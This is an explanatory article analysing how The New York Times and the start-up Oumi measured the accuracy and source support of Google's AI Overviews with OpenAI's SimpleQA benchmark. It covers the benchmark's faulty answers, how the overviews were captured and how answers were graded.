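# How The New York Times and Oumi tested the accuracy of Google's AI Overviews in 2026

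## What was tested, who tested it and what they reported

An AI Overview is a summary, written by Google's AI, that appears above the ordinary search results and links to web pages. *How Accurate Are Google's A.I. Overviews?* (The New York Times, April 2026) reports a test of how often these summaries are correct. The start-up Oumi ran the test at the newspaper's request in October 2025 and again in February 2026. It found that 85% of the answers were correct in October and 91% in February, but the linked pages supported the answers less often in February.

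### How Google makes an AI Overview

Google began placing AI Overviews at the top of its results pages in 2024. When someone enters a query, Google's search system first looks for relevant pages. According to the marketing news site PPC Land, it may run several related searches instead of only the one the user typed, which Google calls query fan-out. A customised version of Gemini, Google's family of AI models, then writes a short text from the material, and Google adds links to pages meant to support it. According to Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025), the model works with the company's ranking systems and its Knowledge Graph, a large database of facts.

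A chatbot without access to search, by contrast, composes its answer only from its numerical parameters, which hold traces of the enormous body of text it was trained on, so it has no page to draw on or source to show. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) places the overviews closer to retrieval-augmented generation, which means finding documents first and then writing from them. Google stressed in a blog post, *AI Overviews*, that the summaries are "not simply generating an output based on training data", and it has said elsewhere that they generally do not "hallucinate" (state invented things as fact) in the way other AI products might. The Times reported that in Google's own analysis of Gemini 3, the model produced incorrect information 28% of the time. Google said that AI Overviews were more accurate than Gemini operating alone, which gives a rough indication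 of what search adds.

Even with retrieval, an AI Overview can be wrong because the search turns up poor pages. When asked when Bob Marley's home became a museum, Google's system answered 1987, but the museum opened on 11 May 1986. The Times followed the three links under that answer and found a Facebook post that gave no opening date, a travel blog with inexact information and a Wikipedia page that gave both years. The model can also give a wrong answer when the search finds the right page. For a question about the year the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, the overview linked to the organisation's website, which lists Ma as an inductee, but stated that there was no record of his induction.

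Google's *Q2 earnings call* of July 2025 reported that AI Overviews had more than 2 billion monthly users in over 200 countries and territories. By May 2026 they had more than 2.5 billion, according to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026), in *I/O 2026*. Users cannot switch AI Overviews off, although a filter labelled "Web" reduces a results page to plain links. Google shows an overview only when its systems predict that one will be especially helpful, so a tester can grade only those searches. The product has changed since the test. In July 2026 Pichai (2026) said in *Q2 2026 earnings call* that Google had recently combined AI Overviews and AI Mode, its conversational form of search, into a single experience.

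Google warns in small print under each AI Overview that "AI can make mistakes, so double-check responses". Its help page, *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, says the overviews "can and will make mistakes" and advises readers to check important information in more than one place and to click the links to supporting material. The usefulness of that advice depends on the quality of the links, which is one reason to test them as well as the answers.

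### Who ran the test, and their interests

Oumi, short for Open Universal Machine Intelligence, is a young company led by former Apple and Google engineers, according to VentureBeat. SiliconANGLE (2025) described its aim as an "unconditionally open" AI platform, which it is building with university researchers. In April 2025 the company released HallOumi, an AI model that checks each claim in a text, sentence by sentence, against source documents. Oumi (2025) introduced it as a tool for detecting hallucinations. According to Oumi's own account of the work, *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026), the Times commissioned the study after it came across HallOumi and saw that the model could be used to examine AI Overviews. Neither the newspaper nor Webb mentioned any payment.

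Both parties had something at stake. Oumi offers a platform for building specialised AI models, and a striking result obtained with an Oumi model is good publicity for the company. It used the study to advertise the platform. Webb told readers they could build models like HallOumi with Oumi's technology, pointed them to the sign-up page and mentioned free credits for new users.

The Times belongs to an industry that loses readers when Google answers a question on the results page. The New York Times Company told investors in its *2025 Annual Report* that generative AI products had reduced its traffic and audience and that it expected this to continue. Its publisher, A. G. Sulzberger (2026), complained in a speech to news executives, *AI, journalism and the uncertain future of the public square*, that Google increasingly uses news organisations' work to answer questions directly, though he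 granted that Google still sends publishers far more readers than rival AI products do. The newspaper is suing OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity over the use of its journalism; Sulzberger did not name Google among the defendants. The Times has also signed licensing deals for its content.

Publishers complain of lost traffic, and Xu and colleagues cite a randomised field experiment in which AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary search results by 38%. *Link economy breaks* (Fischer, 2026) reported data from the analytics firm Similarweb in which US traffic to about 100 leading news sites fell by roughly a third between its 2024 peak and the summer of 2026. The data do not separate the effect of AI Overviews from other possible causes. Pichai said the AI features in Google Search still send billions of clicks to websites every week.

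This is a reason to look at how Oumi produced the numbers, but it is not evidence that they are wrong. The interests involved also do not all favor the same result. The questions came from SimpleQA, a public set of short factual questions by OpenAI, which competes with Google and which the Times is suing.

### Is the answer right, and do the links back it up?

Oumi set out to measure how accurate AI Overviews are and how often they contain hallucinations. Webb used "hallucination" to mean a claim that the overview's cited sources do not support, even if the claim is true.

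This invented example shows how an overview can pass one measure and fail the other. Suppose someone asks Google what year the Harrow Bridge opened, and the reference answer, which is stored with the question as the correct one, is 1931. The overview reads: "The Harrow Bridge opened in 1931. It cost two million dollars." It links to a local history page that gives the year but not the cost. The overview is correct because it gives the reference answer, but it is ungrounded because the page doesn't support the claim about the cost. If the page had misprinted the year as 1913 and the overview had repeated only that, the overview would be grounded but incorrect.

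Webb explained that the two measures also cover different amounts of the text. For correctness, Oumi looked only at the answer to the question, so an overview could get the cost of the bridge badly wrong and still count as correct. For support, Oumi checked every claim, and one unsupported claim was enough to make the overview ungrounded. Longer overviews therefore have more chances to fail on support, but not on correctness.

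Manos Koukoumidis, Oumi's chief executive, asked in the Times, "Even when the answer is true, how can you know it is true?" That question applies to an overview whose links do not contain the answer. It applies much less to the first Harrow Bridge overview, because a reader who clicked the link would find the year 1931 there. The published share of ungrounded overviews includes both kinds, so it is an upper limit on how often the links lack the answer.

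### The published results

The Times gave the results as follows.

| | October 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini version | Gemini 2 | Gemini 3 |
| Google searches | 4,326 | 4,326 |
| Correct | 85% | 91% |
| Ungrounded, as a share of correct answers | 37% | 56% |

By these figures, the share of wrong answers fell from 15% to 9%, while the share of correct answers that were not fully backed rose by half. Pratik Verma, who heads Okahu, a company that helps people understand and use AI, told the newspaper that Google's technology was about as accurate as any leading AI system. Google rejected the study. Its spokesman, Ned Adriance, said that it had "serious holes", that the benchmark contained wrong information and that the questions did not reflect what people search for.

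Most of what is publicly known about the test comes from two documents. One is the Times article of 7 April 2026, whose text the Miami Herald and the Malaysian newspaper The Star also carry. It gives the headline figures, the examples, Google's response and a warning that an AI system used to check answers can make mistakes. The other is Webb's account of 14 April, which sets out the method. Only this account states which AI models did the judging, how Oumi captured the overviews, which ones it had to discard, and that a person checked a small sample of the verdicts by hand.

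The table's figure of 4,326 is the number of questions in the benchmark, but according to Webb, Oumi did not get a usable result for every question. The 91% for February refers to the 1,609 questions for which Webb broke down the results, a little over a third of the total. He did not say how many questions the 85% for October covers.

The bottom row is based on far fewer cases. The percentages 37 and 56 also appear in Webb's comparison of the two rounds, which covers the 158 questions for which Oumi had usable overviews and citations both times. In that comparison, they are shares of all 158 answers, including the incorrect ones. In February, 38% of the 158 were correct and fully supported and 56% were correct but had at least one unsupported claim, so 94% were correct. The Times appears to have used these figures but described them as shares of the correct answers, which would be about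 42% for October and 60% for February. The rise is about the same either way, but the correctly calculated shares are somewhat higher than the newspaper reported, and the sample is much smaller than a reader of the article would suppose.

Webb used a stricter measure for the larger February set. He called an overview "trustworthy" if it was both correct and fully supported, and only 39% of the 1,609 overviews passed. The other 61% were untrustworthy by that definition, which is more than the 50% in his title. That 50% seems to refer to the roughly half of all overviews that contained unsupported claims. Only 9% of the overviews were wrong, and almost all of the difference between 9% and 61% comes from the 842 that answered the question correctly but also contained something their links did not support.

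### The steps of the test

Oumi took its questions from SimpleQA and entered each one into Google through an automated browser. When an AI Overview appeared, the program took a screenshot, converted it to text and downloaded the passages that the overview cited. When none appeared, it tried again several times. One AI model then checked whether the overview was correct by comparing it with the reference answer. A second, an advanced version of HallOumi, checked whether the cited passages supported each claim. Staff reviewed a sample of both models' output by hand and used the error rates they found to estimate the uncertainty of the results. Oumi ran the test in October and again in February, and compared the two rounds on the questions they had in common. The Times applied the overviews' error rate to the more than 5 trillion searches that Google processes in a year and, citing Oumi's analysis,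 estimated that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers every hour.

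## Choosing the questions

Oumi needed questions with known answers so that it could grade thousands of AI Overviews automatically, and it took them from SimpleQA. This choice determined which kinds of error the test could find, and much of Google's criticism focused on it.

### How OpenAI built SimpleQA

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen et al., 2024) describes how OpenAI built the set. Human annotators wrote all 4,326 questions.

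A trainer first wrote a question and its answer, and linked to a web page that supported the answer. The question had to have a single, indisputable answer. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" was not acceptable because both "Chicago" and the name of a law firm are right, so the trainer had to ask for the city or the company. The answer also had to stay the same over time, so a question about a character's partner in a television series had to name the season. Finally, the question had to be answerable by 31 December 2023, so that OpenAI could fairly compare models with different training cut-offs.

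OpenAI wanted hard questions, so the trainer read the answers that four OpenAI models gave to each one and had to write a different question if none was wrong. For most of the work, all four models were versions of GPT-4. Towards the end, OpenAI replaced one with the weaker GPT-3.5, which allowed slightly easier questions.

A second trainer then answered each question without seeing the first trainer's answer. OpenAI kept the question only if the two answers matched and the second trainer agreed that it had one lasting answer. The pages the trainers had found also had to come from at least two different websites.

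One of the resulting questions is "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" (Michio Sugeno). Another asks for the exact date the American recording industry certified Carrie Underwood's album *Cry Pretty* Gold (October 23, 2018), and a third asks whom the British linguist Bernard Comrie married in 1985 (Akiko Kumahira). Dates make up 32.8% of the answers, people 24.1%, numbers 15.3% and places 9.9%. Science and technology is the largest topic, with 858 questions, followed by politics and art. Trainers cited Wikipedia for about 3,500 questions, far more than any other source. Fandom, which hosts fan encyclopedias, was second with 410.

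### Why SimpleQA was a reasonable choice

Because every question had a fixed reference answer, Oumi's judge model only had to compare two short pieces of text. That is much easier than researching whether a claim about a 1985 marriage is true.

The set also allows some comparison with other systems, since OpenAI had used it to test models with web search before Oumi did. OpenAI's *New tools for building agents* (2025) reported that GPT-4o scored 90% on SimpleQA with web search and a smaller version scored 88%. Without search, GPT-4o had scored 38%. The Chinese company DeepSeek later reported 97.1% for a model that could use tools.

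The 91% accuracy Oumi measured for February therefore looks ordinary for a system with search, and somewhat below the best. But the comparison is loose, because a model that can search repeatedly has more time than Google's system, which has to produce an overview while the user waits. Oumi's figure also leaves out the questions for which Google showed no overview. If Google tends to withhold overviews when good material is scarce, the remaining questions are easier than the full set.

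The difficulty of the questions makes the score harder to interpret. The Decoder, in *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, pointed out that OpenAI had selected questions that at least one model got wrong, which raises the failure rate, and had designed the benchmark for models without internet access. Both points are correct, but the questions were selected for facts that models don't remember, and search removes much of that difficulty, since a question about an obscure award is easy to answer with the right Wikipedia article open. GPT-4o's score rose from 38% to 90% with search.

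Some of the difficulty remains even with search, because fewer pages cover obscure facts and those pages are more likely to be vague or to contradict one another, as happened with the year Bob Marley's museum opened. The Decoder retold another of the newspaper's examples, a question about the river west of Goldsboro, North Carolina. Google found a suitable tourism website but named the Neuse River instead of the Little River. Questions like these are probably more common in SimpleQA than in ordinary searches, although neither Oumi nor the Times estimated how much more common.

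OpenAI published the questions together with their answers, which may have pushed the score up. They may have been in a model's training data, and a search may turn up a copy. Google's own researchers guard against this in newer benchmarks by keeping about half of the questions private. Webb did not mention a check for leaked answers. One simple check would have been to look for copies of SimpleQA among the pages that the overviews cited.

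### What the questions leave out

SimpleQA's main limitation, which Wei and colleagues acknowledge, is that it covers only short questions with a single verifiable answer. They leave open whether a model that does well on these will also get the facts right in a long text. Much of what people ask Google does not fit this format. Someone who asks how to treat a burn, whether to repair an old car or which of two phones is better needs an explanation, advice or an opinion, and the quality of such an overview can't be judged by comparing it with a stored answer of a few words.

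The questions also leave out recent events. The Times article, also carried by the Miami Herald, opens with an example. In late 2025 Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, saw a news story about a possible lawsuit over the death of the wrestler Hulk Hogan and asked Google when Hogan had died. The overview read, "There are no credible reports of Hulk Hogan being deceased." Directly below it was a Daily Mail article headlined "Mystery Deepens Over Hulk Hogan's Death".

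Oumi's test could not have caught this error, because Hogan died in 2025 and every SimpleQA question had to be answerable by the end of 2023. The anecdote shows a real weakness, since people often use search engines to look up recent events. But the 9% and 15% error rates in the newspaper's results don't cover such questions, and the overviews could be much better or much worse on news than on older facts. Oumi could have added questions from a set such as FreshQA, which other researchers built in 2023 to test knowledge that changes quickly, but it would then have had to update the answers for each round.

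### How wrong reference answers affect the score

After the Times article appeared, Google complained more strongly about wrong information in the benchmark. *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (Ortiz, 2026) quotes the company as calling SimpleQA "an old benchmark that is known for being full of errors".

OpenAI estimates that about 3% of the questions are faulty. To get this figure, Wei and colleagues had a third trainer answer 1,000 randomly chosen questions. An AI grader marked 944 of the answers as matching the reference answers, and the researchers checked the other 56 by hand. They found that 15 of these did match, and that another 13 were incomplete or contradicted the page the trainer had cited. The remaining 28 questions, or 2.8%, had a real problem.

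Wei and colleagues describe several kinds of problems with the questions, few of them plain mistakes. Some questions were ambiguous, such as one that asked for the distance between two cities without specifying driving or flying. On others, reputable sources disagreed, as History.com and Wikipedia do on the date Richard Nixon retired from the US Naval Reserve. A few had more than one right answer. John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce appeared at the Pacific National Exhibition in both 2014 and 2015, so a system could give a correct year and still be marked wrong.

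The effect on Oumi's result is easy to estimate. Suppose that 3% of the questions are faulty and that a judge model always marks a good answer to a faulty question as wrong. Even a flawless system would then score only 97%. For any other system,

measured accuracy = true accuracy × 0.97.

Dividing February's 91% by 0.97 gives a true accuracy of about 94%. The same correction raises October's 85% to about 88%. On these assumptions, errors in the benchmark account for roughly a third of the answers that Oumi counted as wrong in February. That is a substantial share, but about 97 out of 100 questions are sound, so "full of errors" does not describe the benchmark well.

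The calculation assumes that the judge model makes no other mistakes, that the 1,609 questions behind the February figure have the same share of faults as the whole set, and that the overviews are as accurate on faulty questions as on the rest. None of these assumptions is certain, but small departures from them would not change the result much.

A more serious problem is that an overview can repeat a wrong reference answer. OpenAI's trainers relied heavily on Wikipedia, and Google's system often draws on it too. If an article gives the wrong year, the trainers may have copied it into the benchmark, and an overview that repeats the error counts as correct. If this happened on every faulty question, true accuracy in February would have been 88%, below the measured figure. That is unlikely, because some faulty questions have two defensible answers, and an overview that gives either one has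 not made a mistake. A better guess is about 94%.

The estimate of 3% is also uncertain. With a sample of 1,000, the real share could be between about 2% and 4% by chance alone, which would put the corrected accuracy between 93% and 95%. Wei and colleagues did not examine the 944 answers that the grader accepted. Three trainers who read the same flawed article would also have agreed with one another. DeepSeek's results provide a rough check. Its model scored 97.1% with tools and the previous version scored 96.8%, both close to the expected ceiling. A system that reports what it finds on the web could hardly have scored that high if a tenth of the reference answers were unusable.

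Faulty answers in the question set do not explain the improvement from October to February. Oumi used the same set in both rounds, so the faults should have lowered both scores by about the same amount. After the correction, the scores are still about six points apart.

### Google's corrected version of the set

Google's complaint predates the Times article. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Google researchers Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) described OpenAI's set as an industry standard, but they found incorrect answers, an uneven mix of topics and many near-copies. For example, 119 questions, or 2.7% of the total, ask when Colombian municipalities were founded. The researchers suspect that the way OpenAI rewarded its trainers encouraged them to write many similar questions.

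Such clusters can affect a score even if every reference answer is right. Google's system probably does equally well or badly on most of the Colombian questions, because it will find the same kinds of pages for each. If it got them all wrong, its score on the full set would fall by 2.7 points, almost as much as it would from all the faulty reference answers together.

Haas and colleagues reduced the 4,326 questions to 1,000 in steps, and recorded how well Gemini 2.5 Pro, without search, answered the questions that remained after each step. The score in the table is an F-score, which combines the share of all questions a model gets right with the share it gets right among those it tries to answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro tries to answer nearly all of them, so its F-score is almost the same as its accuracy.

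| Step | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro's score |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1% |
| Keep only questions with different source pages | 3,095 | 54.3% |
| Remove near-copies | 2,664 | 54.4% |
| Remove questions whose source sites restrict use by AI companies | 1,855 | 55.0% |
| Balance topics and types of answer | 1,218 | 54.0% |
| Remove or correct questions with conflicting sources | 1,073 | 56.5% |
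| Accept a range of values for numerical answers | 1,073 | 58.4% |
| Remove questions that all the leading models tested answered correctly | 1,000 | 55.6% |

Haas and colleagues removed most of the discarded questions because they were repetitive, came from restricted sites or belonged to an overrepresented group, not because they were faulty. The step that dealt with conflicting sources removed 145 of 1,218 questions, or 12%. This is four times OpenAI's estimate of the share of faulty questions, but the two figures measure different things. When Haas and colleagues chose between similar questions in the earlier steps, they preferred those that three leading models had all answered incorrectly. Models are especially likely to be marked wrong when the reference answer is itself wrong, so faulty questions made up a larger share of the set by the time the researchers looked for them.

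The table also shows that cleaning made the benchmark easier. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 54.0% to 58.4% as Haas and colleagues resolved conflicts and allowed some leeway on numbers. They then kept the hardest questions so that future models would have room to improve, and the score fell to 55.6%.

In Oumi's defense, Webb wrote that Gemini models score within about 3 points on the two sets, according to public leaderboards, which would mean that the choice between them makes little difference. Haas and colleagues also found small differences. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.5 points higher on the verified set, and two smaller Gemini models scored 1.4 and 0.4 points lower. But the scores are close partly because removing bad questions and removing easy ones had opposite effects, so the small differences don't show that the bad questions were harmless.

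The scores also come from models working without search. A model that can answer only 55% of the questions would have missed nearly half of the faulty ones anyway, so a 3% share of faulty questions lowers its score by about 1.7 points, which is small compared with its 45% error rate. For a system with a true accuracy of 94%, the same faults lower the score by about 2.8 points, compared with a true error rate of only 6%. Webb's comparison therefore does not answer Google's objection for a product like AI Overviews.

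According to Webb, Google said it preferred SimpleQA Verified when it responded to the test of AI Overviews, a search product. But Haas and colleagues recommend this set only for testing what a model knows without search because, they report, models with tools score almost perfectly on it. If a model with search can answer nearly all of these questions, including many that Haas and colleagues kept for their difficulty, then hard questions don't fully explain the errors that remain in AI Overviews after the correction.

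Webb also asked whether it was valid to criticize Oumi for not testing Google's product on a dataset made by Google. Independence is a fair concern, but Oumi could have kept its own test and still used the corrections. SimpleQA Verified contains slightly less than a quarter of the original questions. If the 1,609 usable overviews from February were spread evenly over the original set, about 370 of them answer questions that are also in the verified version. Oumi could have regraded those with the corrected reference answers, without running any new searches. The result would have had a margin of error of about 3 points either way and leaned towards hard questions, but it would have been a more direct reply than a comparison of Gemini's scores without search. Webb did not report such a calculation.

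### Do people search like this?

Google also complained that people do not search this way. Maarten Sap, who studies language technology at Carnegie Mellon University, told Ortiz that this complaint was "somewhat valid". Sap added that outside evaluations are crucial because they avoid conflicts of interest, and approved of testing the product through its normal interface, since Google does not offer researchers more controlled access.

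Google is right that SimpleQA doesn't reflect what people usually search for. Trainers wrote its questions to make GPT-4 fail, and few people need to know the exact day an album went Gold. That doesn't mean AI Overviews are more accurate in everyday use. Common questions about well-known subjects are probably easier than SimpleQA's, which would make Oumi's error rate too high. Questions about health, money or this morning's news may be harder, and they often need longer answers, in which more can go wrong. The difference is a reason not to apply the 9% error rate to all searches, but the right number could be higher or lower.

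Google's researchers have tried to write more realistic questions. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 2,104 questions that reflect what many users want to know. Some look like real searches, such as "kevin abstract hometown". But the researchers picked the least common topics among those that qualified, then kept only questions that five AI models had all failed to answer from memory. The set is closer to real searches in wording and subject than SimpleQA is, but like SimpleQA, it is not a sample of them.

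A companion set of 1,884 questions is meant for models that use search, as AI Overviews do, but its questions are even further from ordinary use. One asks for the sum of the birth years of three Olympic boxers. Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest model that Cheng and colleagues tested, answered 83.8% of this set correctly with a search tool, but that score is weak evidence of how often an overview is wrong when someone looks up a birthday. These benchmarks also came out after Oumi's first round.

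Natural Questions, an older set that Google researchers published in 2019, comes closer to what Google asked for because it consists of real queries that people had typed into Google. Wei and colleagues consider it too easy for current language models, which is a drawback for ranking the best ones because they all score about the same. That matters much less to a newspaper that wants to know how often ordinary users get a wrong answer. Some of the stored answers will be outdated, so Oumi would have had to check them first, but it could have run a few hundred of these queries alongside SimpleQA to see whether the error rate changed.

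Only Google has the records needed for a representative sample of searches. Outside researchers can use trending searches as a partial substitute, but these overrepresent topics in the news and have no reference answers. Sap was especially worried about wrong answers to health questions, and said this danger is hard to study without knowing what people search for on Google. David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, told Ortiz that Google had disputed Oumi's study without publishing comprehensive, independently verified accuracy figures of its own.

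## Collecting the overviews and the pages they cite

Google does not offer its AI Overviews for download, so Oumi had to capture them from the search page one question at a time. It started with 4,326 questions. In February, 1,609 of them produced a usable overview, and only 158 did so in both rounds.

### How the program captured an overview

According to Webb, a program used a web browser to open Google's results for one SimpleQA question after another, which took some work because Google screens out automated traffic. If an AI Overview appeared, the program expanded it, took a screenshot and recorded the addresses of the linked pages. If none appeared, it waited a minute and tried again, several times if necessary.

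An optical character recognition model then converted the screenshot into text. Webb found this method the most robust. For their own study of AI Overviews, Xu and colleagues instead extracted the text from the code of the results page, but Google keeps changing that code, and they had to write special rules to find the overview in it.

Finally, the program downloaded the text behind the links. Most links in an AI Overview lead to a specific passage. The address contains some of the passage's words, and the browser jumps to them. Other links lead to a whole web page or a PDF. Oumi kept an overview only if all its links pointed to passages and the program could find every passage. Webb wanted to be sure the judge model saw the text that Google claimed as its source.

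Instead of applying this strict rule, Xu and colleagues compared each overview with the full text of the cited pages, and could check 7,491 of the 7,583 overviews they collected. The drawback of their method is that a judge model has to search several long pages for support, and may count a sentence that Google's system never used.

### Why Oumi used the public search page

Maarten Sap, who approved of testing through the regular search page, told Ortiz that it was unfortunately also the only option.

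Google's *Search Researcher Program* gives approved academics more controlled access to ordinary search results. They can send 1,000 queries a day, enough to run all of SimpleQA in five days. According to *Get started with Search Researcher Result (SRR) API*, they receive the code of the results page as a signed-out user would get it, although some content does not display when they open it. Neither page mentions AI Overviews. Oumi probably could not have joined, because applicants must belong to a university, and *Researcher engagement* limits access to researchers at institutions in the European Union who are independent of commercial interests.

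Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, non-commercial researchers can also request internal company data to study risks to society. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit, filed such a request about AI Overviews in the first week the rules applied. It asked for data on how many people still visit websites after a search, which would not show how often the overviews are wrong.

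Testing the public page captures the product people use, but Google may treat an automated browser differently from a person. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026) used 1,000 hand-typed queries for this reason. To check whether automation matters, Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, ran 100 queries by hand and, at the same time, through a commercial service that automates Google searches. They then compared the lists of pages that the overviews cited. On a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical), the manual and automated lists scored 0.67, the same as two automated lists compared with each other. Oumi used different software, and similar links don't guarantee equally accurate answers, but automation alone probably did not change Oumi's result much.

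The type of device may matter more. In the same study, the similarity of two lists fell from 0.69 to 0.53 when one search came from a phone and the other from a computer, while a change of city made almost no difference. Webb did not say which device the program imitated.

### From 4,326 questions to 158

The Times article, as carried by the Miami Herald, says that in both rounds the analysis "focused on 4,326 Google searches". This figure is easy to mistake for the number of answers Oumi graded. Search Engine Roundtable's *New Study Points to Holes In AI Overviews* (2026) made that mistake when it reported that 85% "out of 4,326 AI Overviews" were accurate.

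In February Oumi lost 2,717 questions, or 63%. Webb attributed this to missing overviews and the rule about links but did not say how many questions each accounted for, though other studies allow a rough estimate. In December 2025 Grossman and colleagues got an overview for 86% of 1,000 queries from Natural Questions, the older set of real Google searches. At that rate SimpleQA would have produced about 3,700 overviews, and the rule about links would have removed about 2,100 of them. Xu and colleagues got an overview for only 65% of trending searches phrased as questions. At that rate there would have been about 2,800 overviews, and the rule would have removed about 1,200. Natural Questions is the better comparison because, like SimpleQA, it consists largely of questions about settled facts. Oumi's repeated attempts would also have raised the rate, so the rule about links probably removed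 more questions than missing overviews did.

The number of overviews behind October's 85% is unpublished. It can't be the 158 matched queries alone, because 89% of those were correct in October. The overlap between the rounds allows a rough estimate. In February, 37% of all questions passed Oumi's filters. If passing in one round was unrelated to passing in the other, about 37% of October's usable questions should have passed again in February. Since 158 did, October's total would be about 425. If the same questions tended to pass both times, as seems likely, the total was smaller.

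This estimate assumes that Oumi applied the rule about links before it calculated the 85%. It may not have, since answers can be graded without links. The order affects how precise the figure is, because the margin of error from chance would be about 1 percentage point either way with 4,326 overviews and more than 3 with 425. Webb did not explain why so few questions remained after both rounds.

### What the selection could distort

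Under the rule about links, a single bad link excludes an overview, so overviews with fewer links are more likely to be kept. If each link had a 90% chance of leading to a passage the program can find, an overview with three links would be kept 73% of the time, and one with eight links 43% of the time. Xu and colleagues found a median of eight links per overview. The Times counted 5,380 cited sources in Oumi's analysis, which would be an average of only 3.3 for each of February's 1,609 overviews.

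The small number may have other causes. Short factual questions tend to produce fewer links, and the newspaper may have counted a source once even if several overviews cited it. The program may also have missed some links, which would be a more serious problem. Grossman and colleagues note that Google displays three sources at first and users must click to see the rest. Webb mentioned a button for expanding the text but none for the links. If Oumi recorded only the visible links, it may have counted some claims as unsupported when a hidden source supported them. Someone could check this by opening a few dozen overviews and counting the links.

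The rule could also have raised the share of correct answers. An overview whose links all lead to identifiable sentences is probably based on clearer evidence than one that links to a long PDF. If Oumi discarded 2,100 overviews and 85% of them were correct, the accuracy of all the overviews it captured in February would be just under 88% instead of 91%. Oumi could have tested for this with little extra work by having the judge model grade the discarded overviews too, since it already had their text and the reference answers.

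Repeated attempts may instead have raised the error rate Oumi measured. Google says it shows an overview only when it has high confidence in the quality of the response, so an overview that appears only on the third attempt, which someone who searches once would not see, may be a borderline case with a greater chance of being wrong. Xu and colleagues compared 17,867 pairs of identical searches made on different days. In 96% of the pairs, an overview appeared both times or neither time, but most pairs had no overview at all. If overviews were as common in these pairs as in the whole study, where 13.7% of searches produced one, then an overview that appeared on one day was missing on the other about 15% of the time. Oumi waited only a minute between attempts, so the effect is likely to be small. To measure it, Oumi would have had to record which attempt produced each overview and compare the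 error rates.

Errors in reading the screenshots almost always lower Google's measured accuracy. If the model reads 1986 as 1988, a correct answer counts as wrong, but a misreading will hardly ever turn a wrong answer into the right one. Such errors should be rare, since text on a screen is sharp and evenly spaced, and they would show up as answers that differ from the reference answer by a single character. In February, 137 overviews counted as incorrect, few enough for one person to compare each one's screenshot with its converted text. Oumi's staff checked some of the judge models' verdicts by hand, but Webb did not say whether they looked at the screenshots or only at the text.

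### Different answers to the same question

Oumi graded one overview per question in each round. The Times warned that Google may answer a question correctly and then answer the same question incorrectly seconds later.

The wording of AI Overviews changes often. When Xu and colleagues found an overview for the same search on two different days, the text was identical in only 0.06% of cases. Ahrefs, which sells search marketing tools, estimated a 70% chance that an overview would change from one observation to the next, and captured two different overviews for "renters insurance" two minutes apart. The sources vary too. When Grossman and colleagues ran the same search twice simultaneously, on average 66% of the pages cited in either overview were cited in both.

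An overview's wording or sources can change without changing its answer. Answers vary most when a question has no single right answer. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), a study of shopping advice, two overviews for the same query shared only 42% of their recommended products. *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues, 2025) put 209 yes-or-no questions, which are closer to Oumi's, to Google and repeated them after five minutes and after a day. In two runs, 17% and 11% of the overviews had switched between yes, no and a mixed answer after five minutes, and 16% and 17% had after a day. Since waiting a day made little difference, most of the variation probably comes from the system itself and not from changes on the web.

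One question was whether the Spanish province of Soria borders Navarre. The answer in Google's first overview was no, which was correct, and the overview listed Soria's actual neighbors. Five minutes later the answer was yes, and it was still yes the next day.

These percentages are too high for SimpleQA as a whole, because Kirsten and colleagues chose questions on which an AI model was nearly undecided between yes and no. They also asked for the capitals of 249 countries and territories, and the overviews made one mistake, giving Atlanta as the capital of Georgia. SimpleQA's questions fall between these extremes because each has a fixed answer, but the evidence can be thin or contradictory.

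The variation has little effect on the overall score. Google will get some questions wrong that it would usually get right, and others right that it would usually get wrong, but across 1,609 questions these largely cancel out. However, one answer per question isn't enough to tell what 91% accuracy means for a user. At one extreme, Google always answers the same 91% of questions correctly and the other 9% wrong, so repeating a search never helps. At the other, every question has a 91% chance of a correct answer on each search, so a user who gets a wrong answer will usually get the right one by searching again.

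Oumi could have distinguished between these cases by asking 200 of the questions ten times each, which takes fewer than half as many searches as one full round. If AI Overviews always got the same questions wrong, about 182 questions would get ten correct answers and 18 would get none. If the errors were random, only about 78 questions would get ten correct answers, and practically none would get ten wrong ones. The true pattern is probably a mixture. Oumi could also have used the results to estimate how many of the 158 matched queries were likely to switch between right and wrong even if Google hadn't changed its system between October and February.

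## Judging whether an answer was correct

Oumi gave GPT-5, an OpenAI model, the text of each overview along with the reference answer, and GPT-5 decided whether the two agreed. In February, GPT-5 marked 1,472 overviews as correct and 137 as incorrect. According to Webb, Oumi used the advanced version of its own model, HallOumi, only to check the overviews against their links, though The Decoder wrote that Oumi verified the answers with HallOumi.

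### What counted as the answer

The overview that named the Neuse River instead of the Little River near Goldsboro was easy to grade. Because the two names differ, GPT-5 could mark it wrong without using any knowledge of geography or opening the linked website.

The verdict therefore doesn't show why an overview is wrong. The Goldsboro overview was based on a misreading of a good source and the Bob Marley overview on poor sources, but both count as incorrect. One person could have sorted February's 137 incorrect overviews by cause in a day or two, which would have shown whether Google's search or its writing model caused more of the errors.

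Because only the answer to the question counts, an overview can be marked correct even if it contains other errors. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* describes an example from the Times in which Google gave the right age at death for Dick Drago, a former baseball pitcher, but the wrong date of death. If the question was how old Drago was when he died, as it seems to have been, this overview counts as correct despite the wrong date.

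Oumi used this rule because SimpleQA stores only one fact per question, so there was nothing to compare the date with. Haas and colleagues at Google set much the same rule for SimpleQA Verified. Under their grading instructions, only the direct answer matters, as long as the rest of the response does not contradict the reference answer.

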